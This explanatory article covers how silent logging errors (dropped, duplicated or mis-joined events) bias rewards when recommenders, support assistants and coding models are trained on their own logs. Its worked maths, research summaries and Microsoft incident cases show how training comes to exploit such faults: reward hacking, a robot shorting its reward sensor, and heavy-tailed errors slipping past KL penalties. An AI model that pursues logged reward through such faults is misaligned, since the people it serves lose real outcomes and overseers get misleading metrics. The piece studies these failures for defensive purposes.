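# How silent logging errors become exploitable reward when a system is trained on its logs

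## How an event in the world becomes a training reward

Many companies train software on records of how people use it. An online shop trains its recommendations on clicks and purchases, and the maker of a code editor trains a model on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. These records come from logs, the lists of events that servers, apps and browsers write. Logs contain ordinary mistakes. Some events never arrive, others arrive twice or carry the wrong time, and two teams may count the same thing by different rules. A mistake that would put a wrong number on a dashboard can, when that number is used as a training reward, reinforce whatever behaviour triggers the mistake.

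The *true outcome* is what the designers want more of, such as customers whose problems are solved. The *logged reward* is the number that the training process receives after software has recorded, filtered, joined and aggregated the events. The two differ even when the log has no faults, because nobody can directly record that a problem is solved. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, advises teams to begin with something they can observe and trace to an action of the system, such as whether a user clicked a link. That measure is a proxy for the real aim, which team members often cannot agree on. A *silent logging error* is a fault in recording or processing events that raises no alarm and leaves plausible numbers. It adds a second gap between the true outcome and the logged reward.

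### Policies that learn from logs

The software under training is a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each situation and is usually a trained model. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that trained policies for several products. On the MSN homepage, the situation was a reader's location and reading history, the action was the article to put on top, and the reward was a click. This feedback is partial, because a click on a sports story doesn't show whether the same reader would have clicked on a political one.

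More recent systems follow the same pattern. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that configures a shopping platform's recommendation pipeline, with clicks, cart additions, purchases and paid amounts as its reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a batch job that periodically collects logged actions and rewards from a past period and retrains the model that tunes advertisers' bids.

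In this invented example, a company runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions by chat. Each conversation is a ticket. When the customer presses a button marked "Solved", or an employee closes the ticket, the software logs a "resolved" event. If the customer returns with the same problem, the software logs a "reopened" event, which cancels the "resolved" event. The assistant receives a reward of 1 if the log shows the ticket as resolved seven days after its reply, and 0 otherwise. The true outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved.

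Real support systems have used other rewards. In one Decision Service deployment that answered technical questions automatically, the policy received a large penalty whenever a customer asked for a human. The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which now handles live requests about a referral program, is rewarded based on how many verified claims from human operators' replies it covers and how well the evidence it retrieved supports its own claims. Its developers had to check the operators' claims first, since they could not fully verify about a quarter of them against the records available to the agent. A reward based on ticket status is easier to collect, but it depends entirely on the log.

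### The path of one ticket

Suppose a customer cannot log in after changing phones, and the assistant replies with instructions for resetting the account. When it replies, the system should log the situation, the reply (the action), a key that identifies the decision, and the probability that the policy would choose that action. Many learning methods need the probability because they divide the reward by it. The reward for an action that the policy takes one time in ten then counts tenfold, which makes the estimate of how well a different policy would have done correct on average.

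The first fault can enter here, if the log records an action that the policy did not choose. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, and a typical system then logs the editors' story with the probability of the model's choice. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by overriding 10% of the actions in a day of MSN training data. The performance they estimated in training then differed from performance on test data by a factor of 3.0, compared with a gap of at most 5% with correct data. At the invented help desk, the same fault would occur if an employee rewrote the assistant's reply before sending it and the log recorded the employee's text as the assistant's.

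The next day the customer presses "Solved", and code in the browser or on a server must record the press. This code is often separate from the code that chose the action. At MSN, for example, servers picked the articles while readers' browsers reported the clicks. Errors at this stage produce a record that does not match what happened. A redesign might move the "Solved" button but leave the recording code tied to the old button, or the code might run when the page loads instead of when the customer presses.

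The record then travels to a data centre. *Photon* (Ananthanarayanan, Basker and colleagues, 2013) describes this process for clicks on Google advertisements. The web server that supplies the advertisements logs the user's search with a unique identifier. When the user clicks, a different server logs the click with its own identifier and a copy of the search's identifier. The two logs travel separately to data centres, and because the search logs are far larger, a click often arrives before the search that led to it. Photon therefore retries until it can match them. A system that gives up too early loses the event, and one that retries without further checks can process it twice.

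Filters then remove spam, tests and records of no interest, but a filter that suits one purpose may harm another. Engineers at Google copied the pipeline behind a page of fresh posts on Google Plus, the company's former social network, to build a second page on which older posts still mattered. According to Zinkevich, the copied pipeline still dropped the older posts. The makers of the code editor Cursor once discarded every training example in which its model had issued an invalid command.

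*Deduplication* is the removal of repeated records of one event, usually by matching an identifier within a time limit. Photon keeps a registry of the clicks it has joined over the last several days. Before writing a click to the output, a worker must enter the click's identifier in the registry, and it skips the click if the identifier is already there. Photon discards any click that arrives later than the registry reaches back, because it can no longer check whether the click is a repeat. A registry that covers too short a period therefore either lets repeats through or causes genuine late events to be thrown away. Google had strong financial reasons to avoid both errors, which don't apply to a support assistant's reward because nobody is billed for it. The joined clicks determine advertisers' bills, so a double count overcharges a customer and a lost click loses Google revenue. Google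 required Photon to join 99.9999% of events within seconds and all of them within hours.

At the join, the system attaches the outcome to the action using the key they share. The *join window* is how long it waits for the outcome before it settles the reward. The Decision Service held every decision for the same fixed time, ten minutes in MSN's case, and assigned a default reward, such as 0, if nothing had arrived. A waiting time that varies favours actions with quick results, such as showing "clickbait", which gets clicks fast. When Agarwal and colleagues moved the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest, performance in training came out 1.3 times as high as in testing, and 1.7 times with a learning rule that kept weighting recent data heavily. A uniform window removes that bias, but an outcome may still arrive after the window closes and be counted as a failure. A wrong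 key is worse, because it gives one reply the reward that another earned.

The last step before training is to aggregate the joined records using a metric definition. For the login ticket, somebody has to decide whether it counts as resolved if an employee merged it with another ticket, or if the customer came back on the eighth day. If the support team and the training team decide differently, each has a resolution rate that looks correct, but the assistant learns from only one of them.

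### From a number to a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning tries varied actions, observes the reward for each, and makes the well-rewarded actions more likely and the badly rewarded ones less likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when *p* is above 25%, and training moves the model towards that threshold without anyone programming it in.

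The threshold is correct only if the log is accurate. Suppose half of all rejections went missing and the system scored them as 0. The expected reward would become 0.75*p* − 0.125(1 − *p*), which is positive for any *p* above one in seven. Training would then push the model to show suggestions with a 15% chance of acceptance, even though the training code would be working as written.

Most training methods also subtract a reference level, called a *baseline*, from the reward, so that they reinforce above-average results and discourage below-average ones. If the support assistant usually earns 0.6 on login tickets, a resolved ticket counts as +0.4 and an unresolved one as −0.6. The update thus depends on differences between results. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommender that uses a language model, describes a training method that compares several outputs for the same user.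 When all of them receive the same reward, each one's advantage over the others is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Faults can enter this final stage too. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, from a course on training language models, says the hardest bugs are silent implementation mistakes rather than errors in the mathematics. Its examples include stale caches and errors in masking, which marks the parts of a text that the training step should use. In one MSN deployment, a bug in the learning software reset the range of rewards the model could predict, and the new range did not fit the actual rewards of −1 and 0.

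An *optimizer* is any process that repeatedly shifts behaviour towards higher logged reward, whether or not it adjusts a model's weights. In *AgentX* (2026), AI agents propose and write changes to a recommender system. The reward is the result of a live A/B test, which shows different versions to different groups of users, and this result determines whether each change stays. A company whose staff ship whichever version wins its experiments runs the same kind of optimizer by hand, and a logging error can affect its product in the same way.

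### A loop that retrains on its own results

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, outlines such a loop for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Code in the editor translates users' actions into signals, and data pipelines on Cursor's servers carry them to the training system. That system distils billions of tokens of interaction into rewards and calculates new weights for the model. The team then tests the updated model and, if it finds no significant regression, deploys the new version, or checkpoint, to users. The cycle takes about five hours, which at full pace would allow more than thirty updates a week. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and Bonifacic (2026) reported in November that the product is now called Grok Build.

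In A/B tests, the method modestly improved Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The same post warns that because the model trains against the whole production system, each connection between the system's parts, from data collection to reward logic, "becomes a surface the model can learn to exploit".

The cycle is fast because Cursor's update rule needs actions sampled from the current policy, so after every update the company has to deploy the new model and collect fresh data. Each log therefore records behaviour that the previous log helped to produce, and a logging error can grow from one round to the next. Suppose a fault makes the invented company's monthly report overstate how many login tickets its assistant resolves. If the figure is only reported, a manager may draw a wrong conclusion from it, but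 the assistant goes on answering as before, and next month's figure is wrong by roughly the same amount. If the figure also trains the assistant, and the fault favours one type of reply instead of striking at random, the assistant gives more of those replies, the fault occurs more often, and the next round of training starts from there.

A system that never tries alternatives cannot discover that they are better, so Pinterest reserves part of each campaign's traffic and budget for random bidding choices. This guards against the system reinforcing its own past choices, but it does not correct logging errors, because the outcomes of random choices pass through the same code, filters and joins as all the others.

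The errors are silent because the system keeps working. A record with text where a number belongs may stop a job, and then an engineer hears about it within minutes. A table that has stopped updating causes no such failure. Zinkevich describes how a learning system adjusts to the stale data and continues to behave reasonably well while its quality slowly decays. One table in Google's app store, Play, was stale for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. If a faulty button raised the invented company's resolution rate from 60% to 62%, the increase would also look like an ordinary good week.

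Such faults are also hard to trace, because events may arrive late, out of order or not at all, and a policy that is still learning changes while someone looks for the cause. Early in the MSN deployment, Agarwal and colleagues found out why one model was faulty only after they could replay the whole training run exactly. They add that companies typically do not publish such failures.

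## When a logging error can be exploited and when it is only noise

Only some logging errors change what a policy learns. A small error that favours a particular reply can do so, while a large and frequent one may only slow training. The logged reward can be written as *r* + *e*, where *r* is the true reward, which a faultless record of the outcome would give, and *e* is the error that recording and processing add. For the invented support assistant, *r* is 1 if the reply solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. The error *e* is +1 when the log shows an unsolved ticket as resolved and −1 when it shows a solved ticket as unresolved.

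### What an error adds to an update

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods. For each action the policy took, these methods calculate the direction of parameter change that would make that action more likely (the gradient of the log of the action's probability). They multiply each direction by the action's reward and average the products over many actions to get the update. If the logged reward is *r* + *e*, where *r* is the correct reward and *e* is the logging error, the update is the sum of two averages. The first is the average of *r* times the direction, which is the update an error-free log would produce. The second is the average of *e* times the direction, which is the error's entire contribution.

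The directions average to zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for a policy with two actions. If the first action has probability *p*, the direction is 1 − *p* when the policy takes that action and −*p* when it takes the other, so the average is *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0. An error that is the same for both actions therefore adds nothing on average. In general, an error adds on average its covariance with the direction, which measures whether the error tends to be larger for some actions than for others. With two actions, this covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the average errors on the first and second actions.

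Suppose the assistant can answer a login ticket by writing out the steps or by sending a link to a help article. If the log adds 0.1 on average to the reward for both kinds of reply, the error favours neither, so the average update doesn't change. Individual errors still vary around 0.1, making each update less precise, so training needs more tickets to reach the same result. If the log adds 0.1 only to the reward for links, the updates push the assistant towards links, and collecting more tickets makes that push steadier.

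Training compares actions in the same situation, so a fault that adds 0.2 to every ticket from a phone, whichever reply the customer received, gives the assistant no reason to change its replies. It would have a reason if it could influence the situation, for example by advising customers to write from their phones next time. Methods that divide the reward by the logged probability of the action also need that probability to be correct. When it is wrong, as it was when MSN's editors overrode the model's choice, even a constant error no longer cancels out between actions and can push the policy toward some of them.

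The same covariance also governs behaviour that nobody meant to reward. In evolutionary biology, the Price equation relates the change in a trait's average between generations to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recovers this equation for language models under reinforcement learning, and its estimates closely tracked the changes measured in trained models. The paper calls this effect "trait hitchhiking". If the assistant's replies with links also tend to be curt, a fault that favours links will make the assistant curter, even though no fault affects the reward for tone.

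### The scaling factor for yes/no rewards

A random error, whose chance depends only on the true outcome, does not have the same average size for every action. A log that turns some failures into successes adds more to the reward of actions that often fail. For yes/no rewards the effect is easy to calculate. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that the log records as successes, and the false-negative rate is the share of successes that it records as failures. A true success then earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, a true failure earns the false-positive rate, and the difference between them is

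*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, expresses the expected logged reward as the false-positive rate plus *J* times the true reward. The false-positive rate is the same for every action, so subtracting the baseline removes it and leaves only the true reward scaled by *J*.

Suppose the log records 20% of unsolved tickets as resolved and 10% of solved tickets as unresolved. A solved ticket then earns 0.9 on average and an unsolved one 0.2, so *J*, the difference, is 0.7. If written steps solve 60% of login tickets and links solve 50%, the logged rewards are 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62 for steps and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55 for links. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, but written steps still earn more, so training still moves towards them. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence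 takes about twice as many tickets, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap.

*J* is Youden's index, a measure of how well a diagnostic test separates the sick from the healthy. Rad and colleagues show that the outcome of training depends on its sign. If *J* is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero. If *J* is zero, failures and successes receive the same reward on average, and the policy drifts. If *J* is negative, training makes the policy worse.

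The noise can still slow training considerably. The analysis covers GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If the log never rejects a right answer, the share of bad answers late in training falls with the inverse square of training time, so ten times as much training leaves a hundredth of them. With any of these false negatives, the share falls only in inverse proportion to training time, and the same extra training leaves a tenth. When nearly every answer is right and there are no false negatives, the rewards in a group hardly differ, so GRPO divides by a small number and takes large steps. False negatives keep the spread wide and the steps small.

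All of this assumes that each error rate is the same for every action. An overall value of *J* can look excellent when that assumption is false. Suppose the log is always correct for written steps, but for links it records a click on the help article as a press of "Solved" in 30% of unsolved tickets. If the assistant sends links in 1% of its replies, the overall false-positive rate is below 0.4% and *J* is above 0.99. Yet written steps solve 60% of tickets and earn an average reward of 0.60, while links solve only 50% and earn 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.65. As training moves the assistant to links, the logged resolution rate rises from 60% to 65% while the share of problems it solves falls from about 60% to 50%. *J* never goes below 0.7 during this shift. A low initial error rate also failed to prevent collapse in the training runs reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and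 colleagues, 2026).

### When a fault pays

A logging fault is exploitable only if the expected error differs between actions in the same situation and the policy sometimes takes the action that the fault favours. The error must also add more to the logged reward than the policy loses in true reward by taking that action.

*J* doesn't measure whether the policy ever finds the trigger. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) shows that the push training gives to a pattern in a language model's output is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pattern's current probability, and to the difference in reward between outputs with and without the pattern. If either quantity is zero, so is the push. Rad and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning can't create behaviour that has zero initial probability. A fault in the logging of links is therefore harmless as long as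 the assistant never sends one. It can start to affect training when a new base model or a changed instruction leads the assistant to send links, even if nobody has changed the logging code.

A logging error can be exploited when it makes the reply that triggers it score higher than the best honest reply. Let *h* be the success rate of the best honest reply, *q* the true success rate of the reply that triggers the fault, and *f* the chance that the fault logs a failure of that reply as a success. The triggering reply's logged success rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*f*, which exceeds *h* when *f* is greater than (*h* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If written steps succeed 60% of the time and links, which trigger the fault, succeed 50% of the time, the threshold is 20%. A fault that fires on only 10% of failed links would raise their logged success rate to 55%, and training would still move away from them.

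The threshold is lower where real success is rare. Suppose a reply never solves anything, so *q* is zero. On login tickets, a fault would have to log more than 60% of that reply's failures as successes before the reply scored better than written steps. On tickets where even the best reply succeeds 5% of the time, 6% is enough. The same fault can therefore be harmless on easy tickets and exploitable on hard ones.

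Some triggers don't make replies worse. If a sentence at the end of any reply sets off the fault, the assistant can add it to good and bad replies alike, and any positive error will reinforce it. The true outcome need not get worse, but further improvement slows because failures now receive nearly as much reward as successes. If the fault occurs every time, all replies receive a reward of 1 and the log no longer contains any information about quality. In one study by Zhang that Gupta and Joshi summarise, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on separate problems.

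A fault can also reinforce a reply without recording any false successes for it, by lowering the reward for the alternative. Suppose the log misses 30% of the successes of written steps and records the outcomes of links correctly. The average reward for steps then falls from 0.60 to 0.42, below the 0.50 for links, so training favors links even though steps succeed more often.

### How fast a trigger spreads

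How quickly training exploits a logging error depends on how rare the trigger is and on the optimizer. The simplest model is replicator dynamics from evolutionary theory, which Rad and colleagues use as a comparison for GRPO. In this model, each behaviour grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its reward exceeds the average. With two behaviours, the odds of the one with the higher logged reward are its probability divided by the other's. The natural logarithm of these odds rises by a constant amount at each step, equal to the step size times the gap in logged reward between the two behaviours.

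A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. To reach 50%, its odds must grow 999-fold, and the natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so the number of steps times the step size times the advantage must reach 6.9. For link replies with an advantage of 0.05 and a step size of 1, that takes about 138 steps. After 69 steps, links would still make up only 3% of replies, but 138 steps after reaching 50% they would make up 99.9%. Starting from one in a million, a thousand times rarer, would take only twice as many steps to reach 50%.

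Plain gradient updates are much slower at the start, because the policy has to take an action before training can reinforce it. When 0.1% of replies show the behaviour, fewer than a quarter of 256-reply batches contain it. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO with two kinds of answer, the growth rate contains the square of *p*(1 − *p*), while the replicator model contains *p*(1 − *p*) only once. If the advantage stays constant, the same climb from 0.1% to 50% takes about 1,010 units under their equation instead of 6.9, and about 900 of those pass before the behaviour reaches 1%.

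The short climb applies to an optimizer that gives each variant a share of traffic according to its results, as some forms of evolutionary search do. The long one applies to a simple model that learns from its own samples by plain gradient steps. A large language model follows neither exactly, because it uses the same parameters for many situations, and reinforcing a link on one ticket also makes links more likely on others. When several behaviours earn equal reward, the starting point matters again. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO converges on whichever of several correct answers was most likely at the start, and the same should happen with two equally rewarded triggers.

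### Errors that stay fixed

Some errors look random across actions but never change for any one of them. Suppose a company tests 1,000 wordings of the assistant's login reply, and each has its own small logging error because of its length or the way it displays on a phone. The errors average zero, and nobody could predict which wordings would benefit. But each wording has the same error every time a customer receives it, so collecting more tickets makes its measured score more precise without removing the error.

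An optimizer that picks the wording with the highest logged reward will tend to pick one with a large positive error. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If every option is equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85*s* with three options and 1.54*s* with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the general formula, which yields about 3.2*s* for 1,000 options. It follows because the largest of *n* errors is below a given value only if all *n* are.

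If *s* is 2 percentage points and all the wordings solve 60% of login tickets, the winner will have a logged rate of about 66.5%. A second test of the winner would give around 60% if the errors were fresh noise on each test. If the errors are fixed, the second test gives 66.5% again, and the company appears to have confirmed its result.

The curse requires only that each option's estimate be right on average, not that the distributions be normal or the options equal. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher than the best option's. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own true value. The best option's excess averages zero, so the chosen option's excess must average at least zero.

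Real differences between the options weaken the curse, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original figures to a simulation error. With three options whose true values are one *s* apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54*s*, not 0.22*s* as first reported. At two *s* apart, the corrected figure is 0.21*s* instead of 0.05*s*, even though the optimizer picks the best option 92% of the time.

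Picking the option with the highest estimate also overstates its value less when the errors move together. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err in the same direction, it is too high 50% of the time and right on average. A bug in shared code that raises the measured rates of all 1,000 wordings by the same amount is also a shared error. It inflates the reported rate but does not change which wording is chosen, just as a constant error does not change the average policy gradient.

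Investors ran into the same problem with portfolio optimizers, which divide money among assets using estimates of their returns and risks. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, wrote that their major problem is a tendency to maximize the effects of errors in those estimates, and that an unconstrained optimizer can do worse than dividing the money equally. Kritzman called the charge of "error maximization" hype in 2006, based on two example portfolios, and Michaud (2019) answered in a published comment. The harm depends on how much the options differ. In the test of equally good wordings, the company overestimates the resolution rate, but its customers are no worse off. If some wordings did solve more problems, the company might pass them over for one whose score was raised more by error.

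Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically and combining it with a prior estimate. Suppose the true rates of the wordings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If both are normally distributed, the best guess of a wording's true lead over the average is 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of its measured lead, so a measured lead of 6.5 points shrinks to 1.3. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from in practice. This is a serious difficulty for fixed logging errors, because repeated tests of the same wordings do not reveal how large the errors are.

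### Errors with extreme values

With normal errors, going from ten options to 1,000 only about doubles the overstatement, because such errors are rarely extreme. Errors in logged payments and session lengths can be much larger. For example, a phone with a broken clock might report a visit that lasted fifty years. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with errors like these. It writes the reward as *r* + *e*, where *r* is the true value and *e* is an error that is fixed for each output.

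Training often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is large when the new policy often does things that the original model almost never did. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to a sensible model that it does not exploit errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Some policies then achieve arbitrarily high average reward with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but their true value is no better than the original model's.

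The proof makes extreme rewards more common but still rare, by having the policy produce outputs with rewards above a threshold *t* one time in *t*. If the original average reward was zero, this raises it by roughly 1 or more, however large *t* is. The KL divergence from the original model is roughly 1/*t* times the logarithm of how much more common those outputs have become. If *t* is 1,000 and the original model exceeded that reward once in a billion outputs, such outputs are now a million times more common, the logarithm is 13.8, and the divergence is about 0.013. If the tail instead shrinks exponentially, so that the original probability was *e*^−1000 (with *e* here the base of natural logarithms), the divergence is about 0.99. As *t* grows, the divergence approaches zero in the heavy-tailed case but stays near 1 in the exponential case.

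The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues point out that whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds. This failure cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit, as in a log that records tickets as resolved or unresolved. Capping a naturally unlimited reward has a drawback, however. In their example, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if the cap hid them.

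When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true value has no upper limit. Independence is a strong requirement, and they think real reward errors violate it. The result can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a variance of 4, and the rest have no error. Selecting for ever higher reward eventually picks middling outputs with large errors, because excellent outputs are rarer than large errors. Average true value then stops improving, although much better outputs exist.

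### When the log is the only evidence

If a policy is trained only on the logged reward, training can't distinguish a good reply from one that a fault scores too highly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalises this problem. In its model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and a fixed corruption function for each state determines the reward the agent observes there. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the facts from the start.

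If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well in all cases. The proof pairs every world with another in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same numbers. Whatever the agent does, it loses in one world what it gains in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For the help desk, a logged rate of 65% for links could mean that links work best or that a fault favours them.

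This generality is unrealistic, so Everitt and colleagues assume that only a limited number of states may be corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. Even so, they construct cases in which an agent that maximises observed reward misses nearly all the true reward it could have earned. With 100 potentially corrupt states, its long-run regret is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward does equally badly, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt. These are worst cases, and a company that knows its logging code usually has some idea which records to distrust.

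Extra evidence can let an agent recover true rewards despite corruption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it cannot check a corrupt reward against another source. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also observe a state's reward from elsewhere, for instance through a careful human evaluation. If at most *q* states are corrupt, such an agent can recover a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote over observations from more than 2*q* different states. The help desk could get similar evidence by telephoning a sample of customers to ask whether they can log in, as long as the calls do not depend on the faulty code.

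Without such evidence, an agent can limit the damage by optimizing less hard. In quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of taking the highest. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. Under their assumptions at least 31 states lie above it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of landing on the corrupt one, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. Adding random exploration to an ordinary optimizer gives no such guarantee, because random actions also lead to a corrupt state if many actions lead there. The bound requires high rewards to be plentiful. At least half of the potentially corrupt states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more, and so on up the scale. A help desk whose best reply solves 60% of login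 tickets does not meet that condition.

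## Events that never reach the log

The *drop rate* is the share of events of a given kind that never reach the log or that a later step removes from it. It is rarely zero, because phones lose their connection, browsers close before a message has left, and filters throw out records that look wrong. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010), in *Online Experiments*, describe tests on Microsoft's websites and warn of data loss at every stage of the pipeline. At best, they write, the loss is unbiased and the experimenter has less data than planned, but in some cases it changes the result. For a policy in training, the effect depends on why the events go missing and how the training process handles the missing events.

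### Why events go missing

At the invented help desk, written steps solve 60% of login tickets and links solve 50%. Suppose an overloaded server randomly loses one "resolved" event in five, whichever reply the customer received. The gap in average reward narrows from 0.10 to 0.08, but written steps still have the higher average.

If the log misses successes more often for one action than for another, it can rank the worse action higher. For example, a customer following written steps may have to restart the phone, which closes the page with the "Solved" button. If written steps solve 60% of tickets and a link solves 50%, the link will have the higher logged success rate once the log misses more than one in six successes after written steps, assuming it records every success after a link. When two replies are closer in quality, fewer missed successes can reverse their order. If one solves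 60% of tickets and the other 58%, missing 4% of the better reply's successes is enough.

Whether an event is lost can also depend on its outcome. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives an example from marketing. A log easily shows that a customer bought nothing, but a large purchase may start on a phone and end on a computer, or go through a manual review, and either can break its connection to the advertisement that led to it. Suppose one advertisement sells a $20 item to 10% of viewers and another sells a $300 item to 1%. The first earns $2 per viewer and the second earns $3. If half of the large purchases lose their connection, the second earns only $1.50 in the log, and training favours the first. This happens even though the logging code treats both advertisements alike, because it loses the connection more often for large purchases.

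With yes/no rewards, a loss that depends only on the outcome can't reverse the order.

### A reward of zero or no example at all

If an outcome has not arrived by the end of the join window, the training process can assign a default reward, usually 0, or delete the example. A default of 0 lowers the average reward if rewards are positive and raises it if they are negative.

Suppose links open in the same browser tab as the chat, so the log loses the outcome of 30% of link tickets, solved and unsolved alike. With a reward of 1 for solved tickets and 0 for unsolved ones, links earn 0.35 instead of 0.50, and the assistant learns to avoid them more strongly than it should. Suppose the company instead gives 0 for a solved ticket and −1 for an unsolved one. This subtracts 1 from each reward, so with a faultless log training would favour the same replies. With the fault, steps earn −0.40 and links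 earn 0.7 × −0.50 = −0.35, because each lost failure scores 0, the same as a success. The assistant therefore learns to send links. In general, the policy gains by avoiding lost outcomes when the reward consists of bonuses, and by causing them when it consists of penalties.

Cursor intentionally gives its Tab model a reward of 0 for showing nothing, because the model should not make a suggestion that the user is likely to reject. Jackson and colleagues report that the model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

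On average, deleting an example has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, because in both cases the example adds nothing to the update. Deleting a failed ticket removes the negative push its reply would have received, and deleting a successful one removes the positive push.

The effect then depends on how the company computes the baseline. If it uses the average reward of the remaining tickets of the same kind, the baseline lies between the remaining averages for steps and links, so the reply with the higher average gets a positive push and the other a negative one. With this baseline, deleting 30% of link tickets regardless of outcome does no harm, because the rest still average 0.50. But deleting 40% of the failed link tickets leaves 50 successes and 30 failures out of every 100 link tickets, which raises the success rate for links in the log to 62.5% and puts them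 ahead of steps.

### Clicks, calls and readers at Microsoft

Experimenters at Microsoft have described several cases in which the loss of log events depended on which version of a product people saw. The best known involves clicks, which many websites record by making the browser request a tiny image, called a beacon, from a server. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled this request when the click took the user to another page, and that the loss in Safari was sometimes over 50%.

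In one experiment, additional code ran whenever a user clicked on a search result, slightly delaying the next page. Users appeared to click more because the delay gave the click-tracking beacons more time to reach the server. If a delay cut the share of a browser's clicks that went unlogged from 50% to 40%, for example, logged clicks would rise by a fifth even if users clicked no more than before. Kohavi and colleagues had seen multiple experiments in which an added delay made a change look better than it was. Training on the logged clicks would have favoured slower pages, even though research at Amazon, Google and Microsoft had shown that delays of a few hundred milliseconds badly hurt revenue and users' experience.

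The same fault made some changes that had nothing to do with speed look better than they were. When the MSN home page began opening its link to Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, in a separate tab, the original page stayed open and had time to send its beacon. Most of the measured rise in clicks was artificial, except in Internet Explorer, which finished such requests even when the page closed. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tested a version that updated the page in place when a user clicked on a related search. Logged clicks on related searches rose sharply, but the total number of searches grew less than those clicks implied. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker report another test in which one version tracked advertisement clicks with redirects and the other with JavaScript. The two methods lose clicks at different rates, which biased the comparison significantly.

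*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Skype experiment that changed how the iPhone app received notifications. The experimenters expected some effect on messages but none on calls. But several call measures moved strongly, including the share of attempted calls that connected, while related ones stayed flat. The app stored its records on the phone and sent them in batches over wifi, dropping the oldest when the store was full. Notifications under the new method kept the app awake a few seconds longer, giving it more time to send a batch. As a result, more records arrived from phones with the new method. This invalidated every measure that relied on those records, but not measures based on the servers' own records.

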